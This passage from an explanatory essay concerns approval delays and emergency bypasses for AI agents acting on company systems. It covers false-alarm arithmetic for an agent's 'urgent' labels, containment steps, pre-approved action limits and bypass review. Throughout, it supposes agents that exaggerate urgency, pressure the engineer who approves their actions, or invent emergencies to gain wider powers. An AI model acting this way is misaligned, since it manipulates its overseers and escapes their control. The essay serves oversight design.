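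None of these audits established how often there was a real emergency. The Australian agency that runs the system asked for an explanation of every use, but some providers never replied. The audits do show that people will use an emergency route when it is merely convenient, and that their employers often don't notice. An engineer tired of waiting thirty minutes faces a similar temptation, with an agent also urging her to skip the delay.

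### What an urgent label is worth

As with payment holds, even a fairly reliable label produces mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are truly urgent, and that the agent labels 95% of these as urgent, along with 10% of the others. The share of urgent labels that are correct is then:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 100 are truly urgent. The agent labels 95 of those as urgent, along with 990 of the 9,900 that could wait, so about 9% of its urgent labels are correct. That share depends heavily on how often the agent exaggerates. It would rise to about 49% if the agent labelled only 1% of the non-urgent requests as urgent, and fall to about 2% if it labelled half of them as urgent.

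Exempting requests labeled urgent from the delay could make the label less reliable, because an agent trained or instructed to finish quickly would have a reason to label more of its requests urgent.

Having a person check urgent labels greatly reduces the number of requests that skip the delay. Suppose the person checks every request labeled urgent, confirms 90% of the real emergencies and wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones. About 105 requests out of 10,000 then skip the delay, instead of 1,085, and about 81% of those 105 are real emergencies. But 14 or 15 of the 100 real emergencies still have to wait, because the agent didn't label them or the person didn't confirm them. A company needs some other way to limit the damage in those cases.

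### Exemptions that don't rest on the agent's word

Someone other than the approver should declare the emergency. The agent may have spent ten minutes alarming the engineer who approves its actions, whereas an on-call manager has heard nothing from it. But the manager adds little protection if he hears only the engineer's version of what the agent told her. The exemption is also useless against a ten-minute deadline if managers usually take twenty minutes to answer at night, so the company should measure their response times before relying on them.

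He should confirm the deadline at its source, in this case the disk monitor. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a similar rule for health records. An emergency override would require verified evidence of the emergency and release only the relevant records. But an emergency can destroy the evidence such a rule requires. If the failure that threatens payments has also disabled the disk monitor, nobody can confirm the deadline in time.

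The company can often keep the delay and still meet the deadline by taking a small, reversible step at once and leaving the main decision for later. If the disk really is nearly full at 14:08, the engineer can attach spare storage so that payments continue while the deletion of the old invoices waits until 14:30.

| Emergency | Step taken at once | Decision that waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The disk is nearly full | Attach spare storage | Deleting the old invoices |
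| Someone may have stolen an employee's password | Suspend the account | Deleting the account and its files |
| A new release is overcharging customers | Stop new charges | Correcting the customers' records |

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* turns this into a procedure for incidents involving agents. The gateway suspends the affected area, such as all changes to the billing database. During the suspension, the gateway rejects every automatic request in that area before routing it, so changing a request's route can't get it around the suspension. The gateway also cancels approvals for actions that haven't yet run and sends new proposals to people. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing groups of agents, lets people freeze one agent or a whole project, and has a separate function for unfreezing them with approval. People can also mark a freeze as a false alarm, which corrects the count the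 system uses to decide when to escalate.

Containment steps can also cause harm. Stopping all new charges cuts off the company's income, just as a full disk would, and someone could invent an emergency to cause such an outage. A temporary step can also become permanent if everyone forgets about it. The gateway should therefore allow only steps that the company has practised undoing, and alert a person when each one is due to end.

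A company can agree on some emergency responses in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) describes a system that restricts access when confidence in a user's identity drops, but keeps the permissions needed for designated emergency operations. A separate break-glass procedure could then cover needs that nobody foresaw. In the billing example, the company could let the gateway attach a fixed amount of storage whenever the monitor shows that less than 5% of the disk is free, so the agent wouldn't need to report an emergency. However, an agent that can write to the disk could fill it and trigger the response, so such responses have to be harmless even when nothing is wrong.

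Finally, somebody should review every bypass soon after it happens. Some evidence suggests that a quick response changes behaviour. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of an American medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. About half received an email that night saying that the system had identified them. Of those, 2% did it again within the seven-month study, compared with 40% of the others.

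That is a very large difference, but these employees had no work-related reason to open the records, so they knew or should have known that what they did was wrong. An engineer who believed a false emergency was real may need an explanation of how the agent misled her rather than a warning. One of the researchers also worked for a company that monitors access to patient records.

The reviewer should find out whether the deadline was real and whether a containing step would have been enough. She should also look for emergencies in which nobody used the bypass. The Pennsylvania researchers found the four untreated patients only because they checked for unintended harm every month. If engineers keep bypassing the delay for the same kind of action, usually with good reason, the company should shorten that delay. Røstad and Edsberg suggest using hospital logs similarly, to find out which ordinary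 permissions staff lack.

### Work that leaves no time for a delay

Sometimes even a step that only contains the damage can't wait for a person's approval. Suppose an attacker has stolen an employee's password and is copying customer records. An agent that monitors the network notices and asks to disconnect the affected server. The attacker may finish before anyone reads the request, and a mandatory delay would only give him more time.

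In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue for adding friction to many uses of AI but would prohibit it where time is extremely short, people have no capacity to override the system, and friction would cause fatal delays. They would require it in the oversight of cyber-physical systems, where computers control physical equipment. The paper is a perspective and tests neither rule. Both rules can apply to the same system, since the people who run a power grid may need to cut off a failing line immediately but have hours to decide how to rebuild it.

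Where a person can't approve each action in time, she can approve limits beforehand. For the agent that monitors the network, they might be:

- It may disconnect up to five computers a day, for at most an hour each.
- It may suspend employees' accounts, except those of the people who can reverse its actions.
- It may not delete data or touch backups.
- It may not disconnect the payment servers without a person's approval.

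The gateway has to enforce these limits, just as it enforces a delay. The company can then work out the most that false alarms could cost. If an hour without a computer costs $2,000, five wrong disconnections in a day cost $10,000. That may be a reasonable price for stopping a theft of customer records. The daily total matters because an attacker who learned the rule could set off one false alarm after another.

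A mandatory delay is still useful here, but it should apply to loosening the agent's limits. A request to let the agent disconnect 50 computers, for example, could wait a day while someone checks the reasons for it. Without this delay, the agent, or an attacker who controls it, could invent an attack to get wider powers quickly. A change that tightens the limits should take effect at once.

Approving limits in advance is not enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start of a task doesn't give people the ability to intervene that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. People must be able to withdraw permission while the agent is working, and the software must be able to stop the agent's next action. An employee who sees the agent disconnecting healthy computers should be able to halt it immediately, without needing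 approval.

The limits will sometimes be wrong. If the attacker is inside a payment server, the agent has to call a person while the theft continues. Wider limits would let it act, but would also let a mistaken agent stop all payments. The company can compare the two sets of limits by replaying past incidents and false alarms under each. It would count the attacks the agent could have stopped and the working systems it would have cut off.
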